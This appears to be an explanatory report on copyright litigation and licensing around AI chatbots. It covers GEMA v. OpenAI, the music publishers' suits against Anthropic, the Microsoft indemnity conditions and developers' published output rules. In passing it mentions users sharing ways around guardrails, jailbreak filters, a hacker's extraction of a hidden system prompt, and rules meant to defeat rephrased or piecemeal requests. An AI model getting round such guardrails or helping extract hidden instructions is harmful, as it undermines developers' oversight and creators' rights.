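The Munich Regional Court's decision in *GEMA v. OpenAI* gives refusals much less weight than the American rulings do. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which OpenAI's models had reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular text and only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. It also argued that users are responsible for the outputs because they write the prompts.

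The court rejected both arguments in November 2025. It held that the lyrics were fixed in the weights, even though the weights hold them only as probabilities. German law permits copying for automated analysis of text and data, but the court held that this exception does not cover a copy that remains in the finished model. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because simple prompts had been enough to produce them.

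If ChatGPT had always refused to provide these lyrics, OpenAI would have avoided liability for the outputs but would still have infringed by storing the text. However, the stored copies would have been much harder to prove. The court inferred that the models had memorized the lyrics because the outputs matched them. Without those outputs, a copyright owner would have needed expert help or access to the weights to prove memorization.

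The American judges and the Munich court disagreed more about how the law applies to model weights than about what the weights contain. Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models held nearly complete copies of the authors' books, and he excused those copies as part of a transformative use. Chhabria had earlier called it nonsensical to claim that the Llama models were themselves infringing derivative works, according to Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta*. His ruling doesn't directly contradict the German one, because that claim was about adapting books and the Munich claim was about reproducing lyrics.

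Unlike *Bartz*, the Munich decision would give developers a reason to prevent memorization, or to buy licenses for what their models memorize, if higher courts uphold it.

European regulators have asked for safeguards on outputs without deciding whether a model's weights contain copies. In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the code's copyright chapter promises "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to keep its models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. It must also forbid infringing uses in its terms or, if it releases an open model, warn against them in the documentation. The promise applies even when another company builds the final product.

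The code leaves developers free to choose between filtering data, training refusals and checking outputs. It refers to infringing reproduction, so signatories don't have to make models refuse lawful quotations or poems in the public domain. Separate commitments cover data collection, including respecting machine-readable notices that reserve a work from training. Signatories must also give copyright owners a contact for complaints, but the code has no equivalent for users whose lawful requests a model refuses. Signing is voluntary and gives a developer no defense to a copyright claim.

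### Pages the chatbot looks up

Courts may distinguish between training a chatbot and copying from web pages it fetches, and developers may need different safeguards for the fetched pages. A filter built from an index of known books won't catch text copied from an article published that morning. Instructing the model to paraphrase what it finds, or capping the length of its quotations, may be more effective.

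In September 2026, the parties in the New York cases against OpenAI asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide without a trial whether training on books and news articles is fair use. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on November 6, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, and had not ruled by November 11. The news publishers argue that neither training on their articles nor fetching them to answer questions is fair use, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They also deny that putting articles online gave OpenAI an implied license.

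The federal government sided with the companies on training, telling Stein that using copyrighted texts to train generative tools shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side. Rijo reports that it argued that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. OpenAI quoted 20 supportive briefs on its website on October 30 but omitted Wikimedia's.

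If Stein adopted Wikimedia's position, OpenAI would win the larger dispute but still need to control what ChatGPT copies from the pages it retrieves. ChatGPT's refusals might then depend more on where the text came from than on what the user asked for. OpenAI could be allowed to train a model on an article but have to keep the model from repeating that article when a search retrieves it.

The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court, where Justice Amit Bansal gave India's first decision on whether training a language model on protected works infringes copyright. In *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, Srinivas and Vinu (2026) call the outcome a "narrow escape" for OpenAI. The title refers to the distinction between text a model has memorized and text it looks up.

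### Safeguards as proof of knowledge

Copyright owners have argued that a developer's safeguards are evidence of what it knows. Before *Cox v. Sony*, a contributory infringement claim could rest on knowledge of specific infringements by users. In March 2025, Judge Lee dismissed the contributory claim in the music publishers' first case against Anthropic, partly because they hadn't shown that Anthropic had such knowledge. The publishers then used the argument about safeguards to revive the claim.

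Complete Music Update's *Guardrails aren’t proof of infringement says Anthropic* (2025) describes the new allegations the publishers made when they tried again in April. The publishers said the word "lyric" appeared in more than 170,000 records of Claude's prompts and outputs from nine days shortly before the suit. They also said Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown had asked Claude for the lyrics to Bob Dylan's "Desolation Row", and that people on Reddit had discussed how to get around the guardrails.

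The publishers' most important new allegation was that the guardrails detected each request for their lyrics and sent Anthropic a notice. Anthropic had also collected prompts and outputs to improve the guardrails, and some of those outputs copied lyrics. The publishers argued that Anthropic therefore knew of particular infringements, not just that Claude was capable of infringing.

Anthropic replied in May that automated guardrails "designed specifically to prevent infringement" could not "somehow create actual knowledge of infringement". It argued that general awareness of what Claude might do was not enough. It added that the publishers hadn't alleged that any employee saw the Reddit post they cited, or that Claude had answered Brown with infringing text.

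On October 6, 2025, Lee denied Anthropic's motion to dismiss. She wrote that, on the publishers' account of the notices, Anthropic had "actual knowledge of specific acts of infringement", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers’ copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*. She also let the publishers pursue a claim of vicarious liability, which requires a direct financial benefit. They had alleged that Anthropic is paid when a user requests lyrics and again when its system generates them, and Lee found it plausible that the lyrics draw customers to Claude.

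When a defendant asks to dismiss a claim, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would be enough if proved, so Lee had not found that Anthropic knew of any infringement. Loeb & Loeb traces the ruling to the guardrails, which let Anthropic analyze what users typed and what Claude answered. The ruling was still awkward for developers, because a company that did no such analysis would have received no notices.

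The publishers' reasoning is weakest for outputs that a guardrail blocked. A notice that Claude began to recite a song and was cut off shows that someone asked and that the model had memorized the words, but the user never received the copy. A record of lyrics that got through would be much stronger evidence, but it is also the record a developer most needs to find gaps in its safeguards. A company worried mainly about being found to know about copying would prefer to train its model to refuse and keep few logs, because a model can refuse without generating a notice. The model might then copy more often, and neither the company nor outsiders could measure it.

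The argument lost much of its value in 2026. Anthropic says the publishers dropped both their contributory and vicarious claims after *Cox v. Sony* made such knowledge insufficient. A court is therefore unlikely to decide in this case whether the notices gave Anthropic the knowledge those claims required. The records could still affect damages, which can be higher for willful infringement.

The publishers have since used the guardrails in other arguments against Anthropic. Their *Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) has a section on Anthropic's "after-the-fact adoption" of them, which implies that the company could have acted sooner. Their August argument that the guardrails prove Anthropic controls Claude's output counters the company's attempt to blame the user. This argument becomes more persuasive as the guardrails improve, because a company that can reliably stop Claude from reciting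 a song will find it harder to blame the user when Claude recites one.

The rulings so far suggest that developers are still better off with effective safeguards. In *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the absence of substantial copied output helped two companies defend their training. The argument that safeguards show a developer knew about infringement survived one motion to dismiss, but the publishers later abandoned the claims that depended on it. Arguments about knowledge and control also require an infringing output, and effective safeguards reduce the number of such outputs.

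### Anthropic's motion in the BMG case

BMG, another music publisher, sued Anthropic in March 2026 over 493 compositions, alleging in its complaint (BMG, 2026) that the company's infringement was "pervasive". BMG later amended the complaint. Anthropic went further in this case, asking Lee on October 13 to dismiss the direct infringement claim for outputs from every Claude model released after the first publishers' suit of October 2023, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026).

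In its motion, Anthropic argues that BMG has no factual basis for claiming that later models copy its lyrics. Anthropic says that all six examples of copied output in BMG's complaint come from a declaration an investigator made in 2023 in the earlier case. BMG itself says that later models have stronger guardrails. Anthropic wants Lee to dismiss this part of the claim "with prejudice", so that BMG couldn't bring it again.

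Anthropic's proposed cutoff date is problematic because the company's guardrails did not necessarily improve as soon as the publishers sued. The change in the publishers' own requests suggests that the improvement came between November 2023 and August 2024. Anthropic released Claude 2.1 in November 2023 and the first Claude 3 models in March 2024. These models fall on the side of the cutoff that favors Anthropic, but some may have come out before the guardrails improved. BMG's statement about later models might also not cover them.

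The lack of newer examples may mean that the later models seldom reproduce BMG's lyrics, or that BMG reused the 2023 examples because they were available and didn't test the newer models thoroughly. Anthropic doesn't have to show which is true, because BMG, as the plaintiff, has to supply the facts for its claim. A ruling for Anthropic therefore would not establish that the safeguards work.

Anthropic used a similar argument in the publishers' second suit. On August 3, it told Lee that their complaint covered roughly 21,000 works but lacked "even a single example" of an infringing output, Music Business Worldwide reports. The publishers maintained that Claude still generates their lyrics. On November 4, a judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement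 Claims, For Now*. If the publishers can get current models to reproduce their lyrics, they now have reason to include those outputs in the amended complaint.

In its motion in the BMG case, Anthropic also challenges BMG's claim that it removed copyright management information, such as songwriters' names, from BMG's works to hide infringement. A federal statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids such removal. Anthropic cites *Doe v. GitHub*, a case about an AI coding tool. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering California, decided that case in September 2026 and, according to PayAuthors' summary, treated a language model's outputs as new works from which nobody had removed any such information.

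If Lee reads *Doe v. GitHub* the same way, a developer won't violate this provision merely because its chatbot gives a song's lyrics without naming the writer. The decision doesn't make it lawful to copy the song, so the developer would still have a reason to have its chatbot refuse. But it would have less reason to make sure the text its chatbot does supply is credited correctly.

If Lee grants the part of the motion about newer models, copyright owners will have to test current chatbots before suing over their outputs, rather than rely on examples from older models. Developers would benefit from strengthening their safeguards, because claims based on an older model's outputs could fail against an improved one. Lee will hear the motion on February 24, 2027. Anthropic has not asked her to dismiss BMG's claims over the copying of songs for training, so that part of the case will continue whatever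 she decides about Claude's outputs.

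## Licensing deals and indemnities

A developer can also reduce its legal risk by paying for permission. If licenses let chatbots print whole articles and books, developers would have less reason to make models refuse, and refusals might become rarer as companies sign more deals. But publishers earn money from people who pay to read their work, so they may insist on licenses that forbid chatbots from giving it away.

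The terms of these deals help show which is happening and what developers think they need permission to output. The evidence is limited because companies usually keep the contracts confidential and announce only the main points.

### What news publishers have sold

OpenAI's first license from a news organization, in 2023, let it train on part of the archive of the Associated Press (AP), according to a news report reposted on downes.ca. The license is compatible with OpenAI's position that training on publicly available text is fair use, because a company that holds this position may still pay for material it can't otherwise get. OpenAI wrote in January 2024 that one aim of its partnerships was to train on "additional historical, non-publicly available content".

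The deal with Axel Springer, the German owner of *Bild* and Politico, also covered what ChatGPT shows its users. It came two weeks before The New York Times sued OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* (2023), ChatGPT would summarize selected articles, including some paywalled ones, with attribution and links to the full text. OpenAI could also train on Axel Springer's content. OpenAI's *Global news partnerships* announces similar terms with Le Monde and Prisa Media, including "select summaries" with links.

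The terms announced in OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) are broader and vaguer. OpenAI may "display content" from newspapers such as The Wall Street Journal in its answers and use it "to enhance its products". Displaying content could mean printing several paragraphs or only a summary. Enhancing products probably includes training, though the announcement doesn't mention it.

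OpenAI seems to have been more willing to pay for display than for training. In its failed talks with the Times, it offered what it called a "high-value partnership" around real-time display, and told the newspaper that its articles "didn't meaningfully contribute" to training existing models. OpenAI had an obvious interest in playing down the value of articles it had already used without paying. Still, the offer is consistent with OpenAI believing that it could train without permission but being less sure that it could show users the day's news.

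Two deals from late 2026 also concern the answers that models give. On November 30, Apple announced partnerships that bring publishers' past and real-time reporting into the responses of its assistant, Siri AI. The responses will link to the sources, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Taps News Publishers to Power Responses From Siri AI* (2026).

Earlier that month, Adweek reported that Anthropic had paid a digital news publisher for a license for the first time. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) summarizes the report, which relied on two unnamed people. Claude gave users election-night data credited to the AP. Copyright doesn't protect facts such as polling figures, so Anthropic was probably paying the AP more for a fast and reliable supply of data than for permission to copy prose. Publishers had been blocking Anthropic's web crawlers. As recently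 as August, media executives had said that Anthropic considered its use of their content fair use and had no plans for licensing deals. The AP deal doesn't show that Anthropic has changed its position on fair use.

A copyright lawsuit can also end in a license that gives the developer more text to train on. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI by signing an agreement with the company. Christofoletti (2026) writes in *Acordo de UOL e Folha com OpenAI é boa notícia pra quem?* that Folha and its sister company UOL supply journalism for training models under that agreement.

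### A word limit for books

The most specific public rule on model output comes from a book license. In November 2024, HarperCollins was asking nonfiction authors to license their older books to a technology company for three years so it could train a model on them. The company would pay $5,000 per title, split equally between author and publisher. HarperCollins didn't name the company, but Jane Friedman's *HarperCollins secures AI licensing deal for nonfiction backlist* identifies it as Microsoft.

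The Australian Society of Authors' *HarperCollins AI deal* (2024) lists the conditions the AI company must meet. It must limit its model's outputs to 200 consecutive words "and/or" 5% of a book's text across a user's session. It must also forbid commercial users from trying to infringe the books' copyright, monitor infringing uses, promptly deal with reported breaches, and promise not to take data from an agreed list of pirate sites.

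An engineer could test a model against the word limit, but not against the "materially diminish" standard that Anthropic accepted from the music publishers. The limit would still be hard to enforce through refusal training alone, because the model would have to recognize each book and keep count of how much it had quoted. An output filter could enforce it more reliably if it had copies of the books to compare against. Judge Alsup left open whether a developer may keep such copies. A license could settle that question for the books it covers, since the publisher supplies the files.

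The 200-word limit in the HarperCollins contract is fairly generous. It is at least four times as long as any passage Meta's expert could get Llama to copy from the books in *Kadrey*. A model that won't quote two sentences from a licensed HarperCollins book is much stricter than the contract requires.

The Australian Society of Authors doubts that the limit can stop a determined user, who could collect a book in small pieces over several sessions. At 5% a session, 20 sessions would be enough in principle. That would be tedious, so the limit may still protect most sales. The Bookseller's *HarperCollins and AI* describes the limit's purpose as "maintaining the integrity and value" of the original work.

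Like HarperCollins, the academic publisher Taylor & Francis has asked for such limits. It told Times Higher Education that its 2024 agreement with Microsoft includes "limits on verbatim text reproduction" and reflects agreements already in place with many other partners. It didn't specify a word limit.

### The Bartz settlement

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors is much larger than any of these deals, but it isn't a license. It ended the dispute over Anthropic's library of pirated books, and a judge gave it final approval on July 20, 2026. The payment covers about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,000 each before legal fees, according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). Owners had claimed payment for 91.3% of the works by April.

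The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) covers only the books on an agreed list. To be listed, a book must have an ISBN or an Amazon identification number, and its owner must have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration must also have come either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. At the statutory maximum of $150,000 per work, 482,000 works could have cost Anthropic about $72 billion, which helps explain why it settled after winning the part of the case about training.

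In return, the owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past downloading, scanning, storage and use of the listed books, including for training. Under the agreement, "no claims based on the output of AI models are released". The release also excludes anything Anthropic did after August 25, 2025, and is not a license to train on any copyrighted work or to create infringing outputs. An owner could therefore accept the settlement money and still sue if Claude recited a chapter of one of these books today.

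The settlement leaves out claims about Claude's output, possibly because the authors had never made any. Although Anthropic has paid $1.5 billion, it therefore has as much legal reason as before to stop Claude from reciting the books. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, although it told the court that it had not trained any commercially released model on those collections.

The settlement doesn't set a market price for books. HarperCollins's license costs more per title, at $5,000 for three years, but it permits future training, which the settlement does not.

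### Whether licenses replace refusals

There seems to be no public evidence that a license has changed what a model will reproduce from memory. In January 2024, OpenAI promised to drive regurgitation to zero. The same post named the AP and Axel Springer as partners but made no exception for their articles. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a page updated since then, lists News Corp and other partners and also makes no exception for them. It quotes an executive who says that OpenAI's models "have safeguards to avoid replicating the material they learn from".

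To test whether licenses replace refusals, researchers could ask ChatGPT models released before and after the News Corp deal for equally widespread articles from The Wall Street Journal, which is licensed, and The New York Times, which is not. If licenses have this effect, the newer models should recite more of the Journal than the older ones did, with no similar change for the Times.

The announced terms mostly suggest that developers still need refusals after buying a license. Axel Springer sold summaries with links, and a link is worth little to a publisher if the reader already has the whole article. HarperCollins allowed training on condition that the model's quotations stay short. Tobitt reports that News Corp's separate deal with Meta is worth up to $50 million a year. The company would find it harder to sell such a deal to anyone else if an unlicensed chatbot gave away News Corp's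 articles.

Licensing may also make unlicensed copying riskier for developers. Market harm counts against fair use, and according to the National Law Review, courts will probably examine in future cases whether AI systems interfere with developing licensing markets. If publishers can show that companies pay to display their articles, a developer that displays similar articles without paying will find it harder to argue that it does not harm the market.

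The News Corp deal fits this pattern least well, because permission to "display content" might include long quotations. A new kind of license could also weaken publishers' interest in refusals. In November 2026, Yahoo became the first company to sign a collective license that pays publishers according to how their content is used. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) quotes a Digiday report that payments depend on how much content an AI product uses or displays and on whether it credits the publisher. Using an article to check a fact might earn the publisher less than other uses. Under such a license, a publisher could welcome long quotations because they bring in money, and the developer would have a financial reason to keep them short even where it had no legal reason to do so.

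### How an indemnity spreads filters

Many businesses use language models that they didn't train, and they worry about being sued over what those models produce. Some suppliers offer an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's legal costs. Microsoft's is called the Customer Copyright Commitment. For a company that builds a writing assistant on the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, it works like this:

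1. The company sets up the safeguards that Microsoft requires, tests its product for copied text and keeps a report of the results.
2. A copyright owner sues the company over something the assistant wrote.
3. The company asks Microsoft to defend it, and shows that it met the requirements.
4. Microsoft defends the company and pays if it loses.

Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists the conditions, most of which took effect on December 1, 2023. The product's system prompt, which Microsoft calls a metaprompt, must direct the model to prevent copyright infringement. If the customer's tests find "significant ongoing reproduction" of other people's content, the customer must address it. A product for open-ended writing must also use Microsoft's filter for protected text, set to block matches, and a filter against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around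 safeguards.

Some customers show users text before the filter has finished checking it, which makes the product feel faster. Since May 2024, the commitment hasn't covered any text that the filter flags afterward. To be covered for all of its product's output, a customer has to let the filter finish before showing the text.

Microsoft's indemnity conditions are unusually direct evidence that legal risk leads to safeguards. Microsoft wrote that it extended its commitment to the Azure service to address customers' concerns about intellectual property liability, and it made the safeguards a condition of the protection. By the time the conditions took effect, authors and music publishers had sued other developers, so customers had reason to want protection even if they hadn't been sued themselves. The New York Times sued Microsoft almost four weeks later, so its suit can't have prompted the conditions.

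In this way, filters reach products whose makers have never trained a model or faced a copyright suit. A company may switch the filter off, but it then bears the risk itself, which a small company could hardly afford. Microsoft can also add conditions by publishing them on the same page, and existing customers usually have six months to comply. Customers don't need to do anything for products sold with fixed safety systems, such as Microsoft's own Copilot assistants. The indemnity explains less about refusals in free chatbots, because Microsoft excluded free and consumer products when it introduced the indemnity for Copilot.

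The indemnity's conditions address only copied text that reaches users. Customers must test for such text, but they don't have to test whether the product refuses lawful requests. Suppose a newspaper builds a tool on Azure for searching its own archive. The newspaper needs no permission to quote its own articles, but the tool may block them if Microsoft's filter recognizes them. If the newspaper switched the filter off, it would lose its protection for everything else the tool writes.

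Microsoft's rules are more flexible for code than for text. Customers can set the code filter to label matches instead of blocking them, as long as they comply with the license cited for the matching code. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, offers a similar choice. Much public code carries a license that lets anyone copy it on certain conditions, such as crediting the author, so a product can show the match with the license's requirements instead of refusing. Song lyrics and news articles seldom carry such terms, and Microsoft's text filter has to block them.

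## What each developer's published rules say

Developers publish some of their rules on copied text. OpenAI and Anthropic publish instructions for their models, while Google and GitHub document filters that check model output. Meta and xAI mostly publish terms that forbid users from infringing copyright.

Published rules are good evidence of what a developer wants, and occasionally of why. They are weaker evidence of how a model behaves, because training is imperfect and companies keep some of their instructions private.

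### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published the first draft of its main rulebook, the Model Spec, on May 8, 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the draft contained broad objectives, six rules and a set of default behaviors. Users and companies building on OpenAI's models could change the defaults but not the rules. Two of the rules, "Comply with applicable laws" and "Respect creators and their rights", bear on copyright.

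OpenAI listed respecting creators separately from obeying the law, so it apparently thought the two were different. The draft's objectives suggest both motives. One was to consider benefits and harms to many groups, including content creators, and another was to reflect well on OpenAI by respecting social norms and the law.

In a one-sentence rule, OpenAI asks the model to respect creators, their work and their intellectual property rights while striving to be helpful. In one example, the model should decline to give the full lyrics of a protected song but offer a summary or a short excerpt. In another, it refuses to provide the full text of a paywalled article. OpenAI sets no word limit, so the model has to infer from these examples how to treat a page of a novel or a modern translation of an old poem.

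Both examples resemble lawsuits of the time. Music publishers had sued Anthropic over lyrics about seven months before the draft came out, and The New York Times had sued OpenAI four months before, in a complaint that included an example involving a paywall. The suits may have influenced the examples, but OpenAI wrote that the draft drew on documentation it already used, so the rule may be older than either suit.

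In the 2024 draft, OpenAI also instructed the model never to refuse to transform or analyze text supplied by the user, and to assume that the user had the right to supply it. For example, a user could paste in a copyrighted poem and ask for a translation. This exception prevents many mistaken refusals because the model doesn't have to determine who owns the text.

OpenAI has changed the creators' rule very little since then, but it has changed how it ranks its rules. In the February 2025 version, the rules on creators and on the law were both at the Platform level, which meant that developers and users couldn't override them. OpenAI later split that level in two. In the version of October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) defines Root rules as ones that no message can override, including OpenAI's own system messages. OpenAI can vary System rules, which rank next, between products or for users of different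 ages, but developers and users can't change them. Respecting creators is a Root rule, and complying with the law is a System rule.

OpenAI's rule on creators oddly outranks its rule on law. OpenAI says Root rules mostly prevent catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, violations of law and attempts to undermine its ranking of instructions. Reciting a song could belong on that list only as a violation of law. Perhaps OpenAI wanted the rule on law to be adjustable because laws differ between countries, but copyright law does too.

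Putting the rule at the Root level could also cause trouble for people who have permission to use a text. If a music publisher builds an app on OpenAI's models so that its staff can search its own songs, it can't switch the rule off with an instruction. It could tell the model that the rule doesn't apply, since giving a copyright owner its own lyrics violates nobody's rights, but the model can't reliably check who owns them. OpenAI itself has a similar problem with licensed news articles, such as News Corp's. A system message can't suspend the rule for them, so OpenAI would have to teach the model that displaying licensed text is consistent with respecting creators.

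One of the three goals OpenAI lists for the Model Spec is to maintain the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI doesn't connect this goal to lyrics or articles in particular.

OpenAI trains its models on the Model Spec's principles, but it says that the models in its products don't yet fully reflect those principles and that the public version of the spec may leave out details. OpenAI also developed a separate output filter under Project Giraffe, which could block text that the model would otherwise supply.

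### Anthropic's constitution and search instructions

The early Anthropic constitution that the music publishers complained about in 2023 didn't mention copyright. In its much longer constitution of January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to care about creators' rights and not to help infringe them, while recognizing that most uses of existing works, such as analysis, brief quotation and parody, can be legitimate. Like OpenAI's rule, this leaves most decisions to the model's judgment, but it comes closer to fair use because it names some of the uses that copyright law tends to protect.

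Anthropic had already written much stricter instructions for text that Claude finds on the web. Claude gained web search in March 2025, two months after the court approved Anthropic's agreement to maintain its guardrails and extend them to new products. Anthropic publishes most of Claude's system prompts, but it did not publish the instructions for tools such as search. Those instructions leaked, and the programmer Simon Willison discussed them in May 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*).

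The leaked instructions allowed Claude at most one quotation from its sources per answer. The quotation had to be in quotation marks and shorter than 15 words, whereas the limit in HarperCollins's license is 200 words. Claude could not quote song lyrics at all, even if they appeared in the search results, and it had to keep its summaries short enough that they wouldn't replace the original.

The instructions also barred Claude from apologizing or admitting infringement if a user accused it of violating copyright, on the ground that it is not a lawyer. This rule protects Anthropic from having its own chatbot's words quoted against it but does nothing to protect songwriters or journalists, so it is some of the clearest evidence in these rules that the company was thinking about liability.

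Willison suggests reading a system prompt as a list of things the model did until its developer told it not to. If that applies here, Claude probably quoted longer passages from its search results during testing. But a developer can also write a rule in advance because its lawyers ask for one.

Anthropic's published prompts long had no comparable rule for text that Claude had memorized. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated April 16, 2026 and collected in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), has a section on refusals that covers child safety, weapons, malicious code and writing about real people, but not lyrics or books. Anthropic was under a court-approved duty to keep its guardrails at the time, so they must have been in Claude's training, in filters or in unpublished instructions.

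### The September 2026 rule on lyrics

Anthropic added an explicit rule when it released Claude Fable 5.1. The system prompt dated September 1, 2026 forbids Claude to supply the words of a song or poem, or any excerpt from a book or article, however short (Anthropic, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026).

To prevent workarounds, the rule also covers requests for only the chorus or the ending, and for a melody spelled out in notes. Claude must not repeat lyrics that a user enters line by line while claiming to have written them. After one refusal, Claude has to turn down any smaller or rephrased request for the same text until the conversation ends, and should offer a description or analysis of the work instead. This addresses the weakness to repeated prompts that the music publishers reported in 2023.

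Anthropic makes an exception for lyrics and poems first published before 1929, and gives a Shakespeare sonnet, a Keats ode and the Italian libretto of a Puccini aria as examples. Specifying the Italian text excludes recent translations, which may still be under copyright. Claude must rely on its own knowledge of the work's date, whatever the user says, and decline if it is unsure.

The cutoff would have been correct in 2024, but it no longer quite matches American law. US copyright in works published around that time lasts 95 years, so works from 1930 entered the public domain on January 1, 2026. "Singin' in the Rain", published in 1929, and "Georgia on My Mind", published in 1930, are now free to copy in the United States, but neither qualifies for the exception.

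In much of Europe, copyright lasts until 70 years after the author's death, so the same cutoff can allow works that are still protected. The German writer Erich Kästner published his first book of poems in 1928 and died in 1974. Those poems qualify for Anthropic's exception, but German copyright protects them until the end of 2044. This matters more now that the Munich court has held OpenAI responsible for reproducing German lyrics.

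The exception also covers only lyrics and poems. Read literally, the rule lets Claude recite Keats but not a paragraph of *Pride and Prejudice*, published in 1813. It has no exception for a short quotation in an essay, although brief quotation can be legitimate under Anthropic's constitution.

Anthropic doesn't give a reason for its rule on text or mention copyright in it. But the reason is fairly obviously copyright, since the rule makes an exception for old works and a song's age would hardly matter otherwise.

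A companion rule on pictures is more explicit than the rule on text. Claude can draw by writing code, but Anthropic forbids it to reproduce particular artworks, book covers or logos this way, or to draw known characters at all. The reason given in the prompt is that "a character is protected on its own", so a new pose or color doesn't make the drawing original. Claude may reproduce public-domain works and a user's own artwork or logo. The rule on text has no similar exception for a user's own writing.

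Anthropic illustrates the rule on pictures with a parent who wants a birthday banner showing a fast blue hedgehog. Claude should recognize Sonic from the description, decline to draw him and offer something unrelated, such as a skateboarding axolotl. Willison tried the same request and reports in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) that Claude offered the axolotl in almost the same words. This suggests that the published text was shaping Claude's answers, though a request copied from the prompt is about the easiest test possible.

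The rule applied to Claude's website and mobile apps. Anthropic notes that its system prompt updates don't apply to its API, which other companies use to build on Claude. Those companies' products would have to rely on Claude's training or on filters to prevent copying. OpenAI's rule, by contrast, is supposed to apply wherever its models run.

### Whether a new lawsuit prompted the rule

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music sued Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and its co-founder Benjamin Mann on August 28, 2026, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic’s Claude Is Facing the Music Publishers Now* (2026). They alleged that Anthropic had obtained lyrics and sheet music unlawfully, trained Claude on them and let Claude produce copied lyrics for users. The new prompt is dated four days after the suit was filed. Willison compared it with the prompt for the previous model, Fable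 5, found that the section on lyrics was new, and doubted that the timing was a coincidence.

He may be right. August 28 was a Friday and September 1 a Tuesday, which didn't leave Anthropic much time, but editing a system prompt doesn't take long. Anthropic might also have known the suit was coming, if the publishers had contacted it first.

The timing doesn't show that the suit caused the change. Anthropic publishes a new prompt with each new model, so it would have issued one with Fable 5.1 anyway. It was also already defending cases brought by other music publishers. In early August it told the court in one of those cases that the complaint contained no example of an infringing output, so it had good reason to prevent new examples whether or not anyone else sued.

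Some of the content also fits poorly with a hasty response to a lawsuit over songs. The rule on pictures is longer than the rule on lyrics and includes a worked example. Willison suggests that Fable may have become good enough at drawing with code that copied characters became a concern. The 1929 cutoff is also weak evidence against a hasty response, since someone may have copied it from an older document written when the date was correct, but it could equally be a mistake.

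The suit may have led Anthropic to add the rule, or to add it sooner or in stronger terms. Drafts of the prompt from before August 28 would help show whether it did, but they are not public.

### Anthropic's prompts since November

Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, on November 9, 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, 2026). The same day, it published a new prompt for Claude Opus 5, an older model that remained available. The refusals section of that prompt contains no rule on lyrics, poems or passages (*Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic, 2026). If the September rule had been a company-wide response to the Sony and Warner Chappell suit, one might expect it to appear there too.

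Opus 5's prompt also tells Claude to help by default and to decline only when helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm". Reciting a chorus hardly creates that kind of risk. If Opus 5 refuses to recite one, the refusal probably comes from its training or another safeguard. Anthropic may have found that Opus 5 handled lyrics well enough without a written rule but Fable 5.1 didn't.

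According to the prompts for Opus 4.7, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, Anthropic may send Claude extra reminders during a conversation when a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, detects a problem or when some other condition is met. One of these is called "ip_reminder", and IP presumably stands for intellectual property. It would let Anthropic tighten its instructions only in conversations that seem to involve copying. The prompts don't include the reminder's wording or explain what triggers it.

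Anthropic tells Claude that it will never send a reminder that reduces Claude's restrictions, so that users can't loosen them by forging one. A user with a legitimate reason to quote a song therefore can't expect a reminder to make Claude more flexible.

Anthropic still doesn't publish much of the instruction text that Claude receives. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about an instruction he couldn't find in its published prompt, it answered that Anthropic adds more text for particular features, including guidelines on web search and citations. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but the 2025 leak had already shown that such additions existed. The 15-word limit on quotations may therefore still apply.

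In November, on the day Anthropic released Fable 5.2, a hacker known as Pliny posted what was described as the model's complete prompt and tool definitions, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026). The leaked file has 953,659 characters, and the version on Anthropic's website has 31,881. About 330,000 of the leaked characters describe tools, so this comparison exaggerates how many rules are hidden. But the leaked sections on core behavior, memory and safety come to about 196,000 characters, six times the length of the whole published prompt. A published prompt without a copyright rule is therefore weak evidence that Claude has no such rule.

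### Filters at Google and GitHub

Google's most specific public documentation on copied text describes a filter. When a Gemini model stops writing, developers who use it through an API receive a code for the reason, usually that the model has finished or reached a length limit. The code "RECITATION" means that Google's system stopped the answer because it resembled existing text too closely.

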